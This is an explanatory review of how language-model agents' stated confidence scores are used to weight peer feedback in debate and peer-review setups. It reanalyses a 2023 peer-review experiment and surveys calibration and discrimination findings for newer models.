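# Verbalised confidence scores as weights for peer feedback among language model agents

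## What is a stated confidence score, and how does it reach other models?

A large language model generates text by predicting it piece by piece, and developers now often set several such models to work on one task. Each model in the group is called an agent. It receives instructions and messages, produces a reply, and may then receive the other agents' replies. The agents can be copies of one model or come from different companies. Commonly, every agent attempts the same problem and then comments on the other attempts, in the hope that one will catch what another missed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system, in which a team of agents searches a proposed code change for bugs in parallel and then checks the findings to remove false alarms. The company runs it on nearly every change its engineers propose, and the share of changes that get substantive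 comments rose from 16% to 54%.

A model's feedback can be wrong, and wrong feedback reads about as fluently as right feedback. Verbalised confidence is one proposed remedy. When prompted, the model writes a number, such as 8 out of 10 or 85%, to express how sure it is. If good feedback gets higher numbers than bad feedback, the model that receives the feedback, or the program that runs the group, can use the numbers to give good feedback more weight.

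Much of the research grew out of multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. The agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise over one or more rounds. Plain debate doesn't directly show them which agent knows more about the question. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with Phi-4. When only one of them started with the right answer, fewer than half of the debates ended with both agreeing on it.

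### The peer review protocol

In a second procedure, the agents exchange criticism as well as answers. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, divided it into creation, review and revision. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the total number of eggs in two baskets when one holds 10 and the other holds twice as many. The answer is 30.

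Three agents solve the problem separately. Agents B and C get 30, which is correct. Agent A takes 10 to be the total, sets up x + 2x = 10, rounds 10/3 down to 3, and arrives at 9 eggs. Each agent then reads the other two solutions one at a time, with instructions to examine the reasoning step by step, give feedback, and rate "your confidence in your feedback on a scale from 1-10". Agent A approves both correct solutions with a score of 10. Agents B and C also approve A's wrong solution. One finds every step logical and gives its review a 9, while the other objects only to the rounding and gives its review a 7.

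In the revision stage, each agent receives all the reviews of its own solution at once, with the scores written as ordinary sentences. The revision prompt calls for a new answer that uses the other agents' solutions and feedback, but it does not mention the scores. Agent A now answers 30, whereas in a run without scores it kept its answer of 9.

Xu and colleagues attribute the correction to the confidence scores, which seems to give the scores too much credit. The two reviews that mistakenly approved the wrong answer had high scores, 9 and 7, so a model that took them at face value would have had reason to keep that answer. The only higher scores visible were the 10s that A had given its own reviews of B and C. A single pair of runs is also too few to separate the effect of the scores from ordinary variation between runs.

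The request for a score copies a field on the review forms of academic conferences, where human referees rate their own confidence, often from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, compared such ratings with the text of about 34,000 reviews and judged the two consistent, but the match is loose. Reviews at level 5 average 511 words, against 239 at level 1, but they also contain more hedged sentences (five against two), and the strongest correlation between the rating and any topic the reviewer raised is 0.13. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) reports that confident referees gave fewer borderline marks at the 2021 AAAI conference. Neither finding establishes whether confident referees are more often right.

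### Confidence in an answer and confidence in feedback

The score in the egg example is feedback confidence, the reviewer's stated confidence that its review of another agent's work is correct. Answer confidence is a model's stated confidence that its own answer is correct. Lin and Hooi ask their debaters only for answer confidence, while Xu and colleagues ask only for feedback confidence. The two scores can differ because finding a fault in someone else's work is a different task from solving the problem. For example, a student who cannot finish a proof may still be certain that a classmate has divided by zero.

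Another worked case from Xu and colleagues has both kinds of mismatch. Elise starts with 250 books and sells them at $20 each over three years. She sells 90 in the first year and 45 in the third, and 50 remain unsold, so she earned $1,300 in the second year from selling 65 books. Agent B gets this right, agent A answers $0 and agent C answers $900. Although C's own answer is wrong, it correctly faults A's solution and states a confidence of 10 out of 10 in that review. B has the right answer but approves C's $900, also with a confidence of 10. A program that used answer confidence in place of feedback confidence would weight these reviews wrongly, even if every agent judged its own answer perfectly.

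Feedback confidence is also harder to interpret. Agent A was asked to rate its confidence in its feedback on C, but it instead gave a 7 for its confidence in C's "reasoning process", then explained why C's result was incorrect. A receiver cannot tell whether the 7 measures the strength of the objection or the quality of C's work, and a high score would count against C's answer on the first reading but in its favour on the second. The accuracy of a review can also be disputed. Agent B reached $1,300 by counting the 50 unsold books as sold this year, a misstatement that does not affect the arithmetic. Both of its reviewers approved the solution, with confidence scores of 9 and 10. Xu and colleagues count both approvals as accurate, though someone who marks the reasoning as well as the final figure might disagree.

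### How a score acts on the group

In the protocol of Xu and colleagues, the score can affect the outcome only through the agents that read it. A majority vote over the revised answers decides the outcome, and each agent's vote counts equally whatever scores it gave. Lin and Hooi put more emphasis on the scores. They tell each debater, in capital letters, to pay special attention to them, and add that a low score may signal uncertainty and calls for a closer look. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of a small model. In each revision round, an agent sees each of its nine peers' final answer, stated confidence from 0 to 100 and an excerpt of their reasoning. The excerpt is at most 140 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the receiver has perhaps a hundred words of argument to weigh against each score. The receiving model has to decide how much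 a 90 should outweigh a 70, and nothing guarantees that it weighs the scores sensibly or at all.

A program can also weigh the scores. *MARGIN* (2026) corrects each model's scores for its past reliability, adds up the scores for each candidate answer, and selects the answer with the highest total. Lin and Hooi use the scores twice: the debaters read them during the exchange, and the program then takes the answer of the agent with the highest score at the end. *MARS* (2025) follows academic peer review more closely. Each reviewer submits a decision, a justification and a stated confidence to a meta-reviewer, another model that weighs the reviews much as an area chair would. Because stated scores tend to be too high, the system adjusts them using token-probability confidence, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced.

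A threshold is a cruder way to use the score. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for programmers, has five agents review a code change, scores each finding from 0 to 100, and by default posts only those at 80 or above. A finding at 79 is therefore dropped, while one at 80 is posted alongside one at 100. A threshold can also decide whether models exchange views at all. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), one model classifies how arguments relate to each other, and only cases below a set confidence go to debate. With the cut-off at 0.70, debate improved 84 classifications and worsened 48. Sending all 2,407 cases to debate improved 249 and worsened 236, so nearly all the benefit came from limiting debate to low-confidence cases.

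### Calibration and discrimination

All of these uses depend on the score being informative, which can mean that it is well calibrated or that it discriminates well. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right, so four in five of the reviews it scores at 80% should be correct. It discriminates well if its scores separate correct reviews from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. A model that gives 52% to every correct review and 51% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but may be badly calibrated.

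The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all cases, where the outcome is 1 for a correct case and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give its standard decomposition into three terms. The reliability term is zero under perfect calibration. The resolution term is subtracted from it, and grows as the confidence scores better separate cases with high success rates from cases with low ones. The last term is added, and depends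 only on the overall success rate.

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect case drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

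If ten reviews are all scored 90% and seven are right, they fall into one bin with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so the ECE is 0.20. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 for each correct review and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If all ten are rescored at 70%, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The whole improvement of 0.04 comes from the reliability term. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because the correct reviews still have the same score as the wrong ones.

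| Scores given to the ten reviews | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All at 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| The seven right ones at 80%, the three wrong ones at 60% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1 |

The perfectly calibrated scores in the middle row are useless as weights, because they turn a weighted vote back into a head count. A threshold would also admit all ten reviews or none. The bottom row has the worst ECE, but it is the only row from which a receiver could learn which reviews to believe. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that a flat score equal to average accuracy has an ECE of 0 but gives no information about individual cases. It also notes that any correction that strictly preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

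Flat scores occur in practice. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) collected 24,500 first-round answers on a multiple-choice benchmark, about three quarters of them correct. The mean stated confidence was 99.45 for right answers and 97.20 for wrong ones. Subtracting 24 points from every score would largely correct the calibration, but right and wrong answers would still be only about two points apart on average.

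### Agents on the same question

A high AUROC does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful for weighting peers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a score of 1. On the second, one response is right and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, because the scores separate the easy question from the hard one but don't help to choose among responses to the same question.

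Agents that review each other's work always face the second task, because they are judging answers to a single problem. Knowing that the problem is hard may help a program decide whether to call in more reviewers, but it does not show which reviewer to trust. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposed a measure for this task, within-question discrimination, which compares only right and wrong responses to the same question. The measure ranked several ways of eliciting confidence in the same order as their performance in a weighted vote.

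Zhou and colleagues tested five models with four measures of certainty. In every combination, the scores were better at telling questions apart than at telling right from wrong responses to the same question. For one model, the within-question figure was close to chance. They used token probabilities and repeated responses from a single model, so the result may not hold for stated scores from different agents, but it is a reason to distrust figures pooled across questions. It also bears on *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which shows theoretically that when agents weight each other's answers by confidence, their expected belief in the right answer never falls from one round to the next, provided that more confident answers are more often correct. For the weights to help, this condition has to hold among the answers to the question at hand.

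Different agents may also use the scale differently. Suppose agent X gives a score of 95 when it is right and 90 when it is wrong, while agent Y gives 85 when right and 60 when wrong. Each agent has a perfect AUROC on its own, but when their scores are compared, X's is always higher, even when X is wrong and Y is right. Lin and Hooi conclude that scores must reflect each agent's knowledge of the particular question and be on a comparable scale.

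They measure this with what they call a win rate, which is how often the right agent has the higher score when agents disagree and one of them is right. At 50%, the scores pick out the right agent no better than chance. The same measure applies to feedback when two reviewers judge one solution differently. In the book problem, agent A faulted C's $900 with a score of 7 and agent B approved it with a 10, which counts as a loss because A was right. In the egg problem, both reviewers wrongly approved A's solution, so there is no disagreement to count, and no weighting of their approvals could produce an objection. A high win rate also doesn't guarantee that a weighted vote picks the right answer. If four agents share a wrong answer with a score of 1 each and the fifth has the right answer with a score of 2, the right agent has the highest score but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2, as Zhou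 and colleagues point out.

The win rate leaves out ties, so it can make a confidence score look more useful than it is. Lin and Hooi report it for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using token-probability confidence. With raw scores, the right model had the higher number in 129 of 212 first-round cases, or 61%. After a separate correction for each model, fitted on held-out questions, the figure was 263 of 394, or 67%. The models had not yet exchanged anything, so the number of disagreements should have been about the same in both runs, and most of the 180 or so missing cases were probably ties. If they all were, the raw scores would have picked the right model in about 56% of disagreements, since Lin and Hooi's program breaks ties at random.

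## What did the first peer-review experiment find?

Xu and colleagues published their experiment in November 2023. In the main runs, the agents were three copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a model now several generations old, at default settings. For each question, they wrote three solutions, six reviews and three revisions, which took twelve model calls, compared with one for a single agent. The prompts contain no instruction to agree before the final vote.

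Xu and colleagues ran the experiment on ten sets of questions. Six contain mathematical word problems, mostly at primary-school level. ARC-c has multiple-choice science questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of everyday reasoning. In Colored Objects and Penguins, the model reads a short description or a small table and answers a question about it. Because of rate limits and a small budget, they drew at most 500 questions at random from each set, so they used only the four smallest sets in full.

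On GSM8K, the best known of the mathematics sets, a single agent got 75.3% right, and asking it to check its own work lowered this to 74.1%. A vote among independent agents reached 81.8%, debate 81.6% and peer review 83.2%. Most of the improvement over one agent therefore came from voting, which needs no communication between agents. Peer review led the vote more clearly on SVAMP, by 83.6% to 79.8%.

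### Accuracy with and without the scores

To test what the scores contributed, Xu and colleagues reran the protocol with a review prompt that asks for the same step-by-step feedback but no score. They did not change the revision prompt, which never mentions the scores.

| Dataset | Questions | Without scores (%) | With scores (%) | Gap in questions | One standard error, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
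| GSM8K | 500 | 82.60 | 83.20 | +3 | 8.4 |
| SVAMP | 500 | 82.60 | 83.60 | +5 | 8.3 |
| AQuA | 254 | 63.78 | 65.35 | +4 | 7.6 |
| MultiArith | 500 | 97.60 | 98.00 | +2 | 3.1 |
| AddSub | 395 | 88.61 | 89.87 | +5 | 6.0 |
| SingleEq | 500 | 93.40 | 94.20 | +4 | 5.2 |
| ARC-c | 500 | 88.60 | 88.40 | −1 | 7.2 |
| StrategyQA | 500 | 69.40 | 69.80 | +2 | 10.3 |
| Colored Objects | 250 | 74.40 | 73.20 | −3 | 7.0 |
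| Penguins | 146 | 79.45 | 79.45 | 0 | 4.9 |

Accuracy is higher with confidence scores on all six mathematics datasets (the first six rows). On the other four, it rises once, stays level once and falls twice. The gaps are smaller than the percentages suggest, since the number of correct answers changes by at most five on any dataset. In total, the agents with scores got 23 more of the 2,649 mathematics questions right and two fewer of the 1,396 others.

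The paper reports that peer review with confidence scores beat every earlier method on all ten sets, though by only one or two questions on four of them. Without the scores, it would have lost to voting or debate on three of those four (MultiArith, AddSub and SingleEq) and tied with debate on the fourth, StrategyQA.

### Could chance explain the gaps?

At default settings a language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs of one protocol on the same questions will differ somewhat in accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that fits many benchmarks. If each model answers every question once, the standard error of the difference between the two is roughly

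√(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. For AQuA that is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 254), or about 3 percentage points, which is between seven and eight questions. The last column of the table applies the rule to every dataset. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, and none of the ten reaches even one.

Wang's rule comes from pairs of different models, so it may overstate the noise here. Both runs in the egg-basket example start from the same wrong solution, which suggests that Xu and colleagues may have reused the initial answers. If they did, the two runs would agree more often than independent runs. Even so, no single dataset could pass the usual 5% threshold. If the two runs on SVAMP differed on exactly five questions, all in favour of the scores, a split that one-sided would still occur by chance about 6% of the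 time, as often as five coin flips all land on the same side.

The stronger evidence for a real effect is that accuracy rose on all six mathematics sets. If the confidence scores did nothing, all six would move in the same direction about once in 32 tries. But the idea that scores help with mathematics in particular seems to have come from looking at the results. Over all ten sets, accuracy rose on seven, fell on two and tied on one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The question totals are no more decisive. By Wang's rule, the gain of 23 questions in mathematics is 1.4 standard errors, and the gain of 21 over all ten sets is 0.9.

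In another experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues opened every agent's instructions with the same stock description of a capable AI assistant. Accuracy was 81.8% on GSM8K, seven questions below the main run, and 84.8% on SVAMP, six questions above it. Both differences are larger than the ones they attribute to the confidence scores.

None of this rules out a true gain of 0.9 points (23 questions) in mathematics. An 80% chance of detecting a gain that small would require a much bigger experiment, with around 11,000 questions and one run per condition. Averaging over repeated runs, as Wang recommends, would reduce the number of questions needed.

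There may be an easier way to check. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi agent peer review*, released their code and their method's results on 14 November 2023. With the answers from the runs with and without scores, anyone could count how many mathematics questions changed between right and wrong. If fewer than about 138 of the 2,649 did, a net gain of 23 would be statistically significant. Wang's rule predicts about 270 changes. The repository's instructions list commands for peer review, debate and several other methods, but none specifically for the run without scores.

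### The hand-marked reviews

To check whether the confidence scores were reliable, Xu and colleagues also marked 600 reviews from GSM8K and 600 from Penguins by hand as right or wrong. Each question produces six reviews, so each set covers the equivalent of about 100 questions.

Most confidence scores were 8, 9 or 10 out of 10, and very few were below 5. Far fewer than 80% of the reviews with those high scores were right. The overconfidence was worse on Penguins than on GSM8K.

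The crowding of scores near the top may matter more to a receiver than the overconfidence. When reviewers use only three values in practice, two who disagree about a solution will often give the same score, which cannot help the receiver choose between them. Xu and colleagues computed an AUROC over all 600 reviews of a dataset at once, which mixes easy questions with hard ones. They did not report a win rate for conflicting reviews of the same solution.

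They use the marking to argue that scores helped only in mathematics because the model's confidence is worse calibrated elsewhere, which makes the scores misleading. This is plausible but thinly supported. The marking compares only one dataset of each kind, and the non-mathematics one, Penguins, is where removing the scores made no difference. They marked no reviews from ARC-c or Colored Objects, where accuracy was lower with scores. Calibration also matters less to a receiver than discrimination. There may also be no real difference to explain, since the contrast between the mathematics sets and the rest is about one percentage point, which is less than one standard error by Wang's rule.

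### The egg-basket example

Xu and colleagues illustrate how scores help with an egg-basket problem that agent A first answered with 9. Both reviewers approved that answer in both runs, but agent A corrected it to 30 in the run with scores and repeated its old equation in the run without them. They argue that scores lead the model to focus on "solutions with higher confidence levels" and less on unreliable feedback.

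Those mistaken approvals were scored 9 and 7, so the explanation holds only if A compared them with the 10s it had given its own reviews of the correct solutions. In that case, its peers' scores had little effect, and A was influenced mainly by having already committed itself, at maximum confidence, to the view that two other solutions were right. That would be an effect of asking a reviewer for a score rather than of a receiver weighing the scores it gets.

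A could also see the correct solutions when it revised. This was true in both runs, so the solutions alone cannot explain the difference, but they meant that A could find the answer without good feedback, just by looking back at what it had read. A model that samples its words at random could easily do that in one run and not in the next.

Many pairs like this would arise by chance. Wang's rule implies that two runs on GSM8K would disagree on about 70 of the 500 final answers, and individual agents probably change their answers more often than the vote changes. Even if the scores had no effect, about half of these disagreements would favour them, so there would be dozens of examples to choose from. The egg problem may not be one of the questions that raised accuracy. B and C had the right answer from the start, so the vote would have been 30 with or without A unless B or C changed its answer.

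The paper's other worked case, about the sale of 250 books, fits the explanation no better. The mistaken approval of agent C's wrong answer, $900, had a score of 10, and the correct criticism had a 7. A receiver that followed the scores would have kept $900, but C switched to the correct $1,300. As in the egg problem, the receiver moved to a solution that it had itself approved with a 10. Two cases are too few to support a rival explanation, and in the run without scores, A had also approved the correct egg solutions but did not act on that approval.

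### The missing controls

When the review prompt doesn't ask for a rating, the reviewer no longer produces a confidence score, which could change the review itself, and the receiver no longer receives one. Xu and colleagues could have separated these two effects by asking for the scores and deleting them before the revision stage. Lin and Hooi's debate experiments have the same ambiguity, because their no-confidence condition removes every mention of confidence from the prompt.

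Xu and colleagues did not run two tests that could have shown how the scores affected the receiver. The first would give every review the same score, to test whether the presence of a number changes how the receiver reads. The second, more informative test would shuffle the real scores among the reviews. This keeps the spread of scores but breaks any connection with the quality of the review, so if accuracy stayed the same, the receiver was getting nothing useful from the scores. Xu and colleagues also do not report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

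Bertalanič and Fortuna show why such controls matter. They replaced the peers' reasoning with irrelevant text and tested agents on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% on its first attempt, 58.8% after debate, 63.2% after reading the irrelevant text and 61.0% after revising alone. So an agent can improve a great deal between drafts for reasons unrelated to what its peers wrote. The gpt-3.5-turbo agents did not gain from revising alone, so this may not apply to them, but comparing two prompts is not enough to establish that.

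The experiment also tested the scores only among copies of one model, where no reviewer is more able than another. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues pair different models on GSM8K. When gpt-3.5-turbo was paired with Claude Instant 1.2, its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0%, while that of Claude, the stronger model, rose only from 85.4% to 86.0%. The reviewers' relative confidence should matter a good deal in such an unequal pair, but Xu and colleagues give no results for it without the scores. Under the full protocol, revisions from wrong to right clearly outnumbered those from right to wrong, but the paper does not break revisions down by condition, so it is unknown whether the scores contributed.

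### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. In *CortexDebate*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran the protocol on five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, but they used it as a baseline for their own method and so evaluated it as a whole.

The nearest equivalent is a study of debate, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models, among them GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth, knaves who lie and spies who may do either. Each agent rated its confidence in its own answers from 1 to 10, and in some debates the agents could see one another's ratings. When ratings were visible, the share of roles identified correctly was 2.3 points higher, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a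 loss of one point to a gain of more than five, which includes both zero and the 0.9 points from 2023. The ratings also measured confidence in answers, so the study does not directly test confidence in feedback.

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of controls that the 2023 experiment lacked, though on a rather different system. They trained one Qwen3-8B model to attach a probability to its answer and another to review that answer with the probability in view. On mathematics, hiding the probability lowered accuracy only from 78.7% to 77.4%, while replacing it with random numbers lowered it to 73.1%. The trained reviewer clearly relied on the number, but comparing accuracy with and without it would have mostly missed this. The small gaps that Xu and colleagues found therefore don't prove that gpt-3.5-turbo ignored its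 scores.

Review systems have continued to use confidence scores. In a worked example from *MARS*, two reviewers reject a faulty calculation of a dog's weight, both with a confidence of 5. One identifies the mistake and the other says only that the calculations lead to errors, so the scores don't help the meta-reviewer identify the more useful review. *Adversarial Review* (2026) includes a version of the same protocol for checking code, with a more guarded prompt. The prompt states that "Confidence scores are signals, not deciders" and tells the meta-reviewer to prefer the position backed by concrete evidence when reviewers disagree.

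Experiments with newer models more firmly support another finding from 2023, that written feedback helps. Xu and colleagues' agents did better on eight of the ten datasets when they exchanged only feedback than in ordinary debate, where they exchange only solutions. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) added a round of one-to-one advice, without confidence scores, to debates among four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Averaged over three runs, the accuracy of the group's vote rose from 29.6% to 34.8% on AIME competition mathematics, from 52.9% to 56.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 76.5% to 78.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

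## How reliable is the confidence a model states?

Xu and colleagues found high confidence scores on many wrong reviews, but all the reviews they marked by hand came from one 2023 model. Research on stated confidence began before their experiment and covers far more models, although nearly all of it measures how sure a model is of its own answers.

In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write down probabilities, and these tracked its accuracy well. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The same year, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express certainty. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) summarise these results as background in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own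 Responses*.

Xiong and colleagues also found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did. They were comparing discrimination, whereas Tian and colleagues' main result was about calibration, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Later comparisons have gone both ways. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while a measure based on its first-token probabilities reached 0.701.

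Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence a model states and the probability it assigns to its answer were similarly well calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with the stated confidence slightly better. They also point out that such comparisons are flawed when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written in its reasoning that the answer is C, the letter C is almost certain to follow in the final answer, so the probability of that letter no longer reflects any earlier doubt.

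### Confidence in answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, a quarter require exact arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest ask for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The model picks one of four options and gives the probability that it is right.

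Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, which is about what a model would get by always claiming complete certainty and being wrong on 37% of the questions. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing, even though several of those five had reasonable accuracy.

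The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a good score can make a model's confidence look more informative than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, and its actual score was 0.04 better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have given 0.208, so the volunteer's ratings improved the score by about 0.10, more than twice as much as Gemini's did. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that models with equal Brier scores can differ a good deal in how useful their confidence is.

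Recognising the type of question also helps on the benchmark. The volunteer got 88% of the arithmetic questions right and 28% of the unknowable ones, so anyone who gave high confidence to arithmetic and low confidence to the unknowable questions would separate right answers from wrong ones well. That skill would not help a receiver choose between two agents that disagree about the same kiosk.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, the hardest of the ordinary question sets, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and school reading tests. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people.

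Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Changing the margin varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. US government life tables supplied the correct probabilities. The models stated an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while the stated probability rose by only 46. Noise in the stated confidence would produce this pattern even if the models had no general tendency to overstate it, because confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

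Models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence follows difficulty. In five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, stated and true probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 in the six others. Claude Haiku 3 did worst. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, so its stated confidence, which averaged about 80%, hardly changed with the width of the margin.

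Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models answered each of 41 finance and insurance questions three times by searching a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of 90 or more. The scores averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a score of 90 or more. Those scores averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of those answers were right.

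When irrelevant documents filled out the folder, the answers that Fable 5 scored at 90 or more were right 88.9% of the time, and only one of the six that it scored below 60 was right. Sánchez reports the results in four bands of confidence, so the AUROC can be estimated. It is about 0.72 for Fable 5 with the small folder and 0.70 with the full one, compared with 0.50 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences within the top band could raise all four estimates somewhat.

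The set of questions is small, and Sánchez's own audit found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When the six models had the full folder, 72% of their answers marked wrong had a confidence score of at least 80, but provisional regrading lowers this to about half. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be less overconfident than it looks, but regrading would not widen the spread of its scores.

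### Scores near the ceiling

Models' stated confidence can cluster near the top of the scale even when their answers are wrong. The five GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reported an average confidence of 99.45 for right answers and 97.20 for wrong ones on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions.

These averages imply many ties. Suppose the agents used only multiples of five, as models usually do. Every score below 100 is then at least 5 points short, so an average shortfall of 0.55 means that at least 89% of the right answers scored exactly 100. By the same reasoning, at least 44% of the wrong answers also scored 100. A right answer and a wrong answer drawn at random would therefore tie at 100 at least 39% of the time.

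The overconfidence was much worse on questions the agents disagreed on. On 1,040 such questions, only 36.9% of first answers were right. The study reports average stated confidence for most of these answers, grouped by what the agent did next, and every group averaged between 96 and 98. The scores were therefore about 60 points too high on the questions where a receiver most needs help. The hard-easy effect would predict this, since agents tend to disagree about hard questions.

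The token probabilities of the same answers averaged 91.69 when the answers were right and 87.14 when they were wrong. That gap is twice as wide as the gap in stated confidence, but token probabilities also vary far more between answers. Their standard deviations were 16 points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, compared with 2 and 7 for stated confidence. Given that variation, the wider gap is no better a guide to which answers are right.

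Models newer than GPT-4o also concentrate their scores on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those cases. Two of its answers drawn at random would both have a score of 100 about 47% of the time.

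Confidence scores that are mostly high can still be informative if the few low ones fall mostly on wrong answers. The six models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, with GPT-5.2 the highest. However, these figures compare answers to different questions, so they partly reflect the models' ability to recognise hard questions.

Small open reasoning models have the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three of them a set of mathematics problems and sampled ten answers per question. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even the scores of wrong answers clustered near the top. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range in ConfidenceBench, so this clustering is not inevitable. The unknowable questions in that benchmark may have helped, since they give a model an obvious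 reason to state a low number.

### Confidence in judgements of other work

There is much less evidence on how reliable models' confidence is when they judge other work than when they answer questions, and it is less relevant to peer review than the evidence on answers is to debate. Most of it concerns judges, models that grade the output of other models. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that research on judges has mainly studied their agreement with people and their biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is an exception, as it measured the calibration of 14 models. *ConfProBench* (2025) is closer to the work of a critic because it asks judges for their confidence about single steps of reasoning, but it covers only models that also process images.

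*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. Ten models judged whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and gave each verdict a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao used a plain prompt, then a longer one to warn the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and tell it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The table gives the expected calibration error with both prompts and the accuracy with the plain prompt, averaged so that faithful and unfaithful texts count equally as groups.

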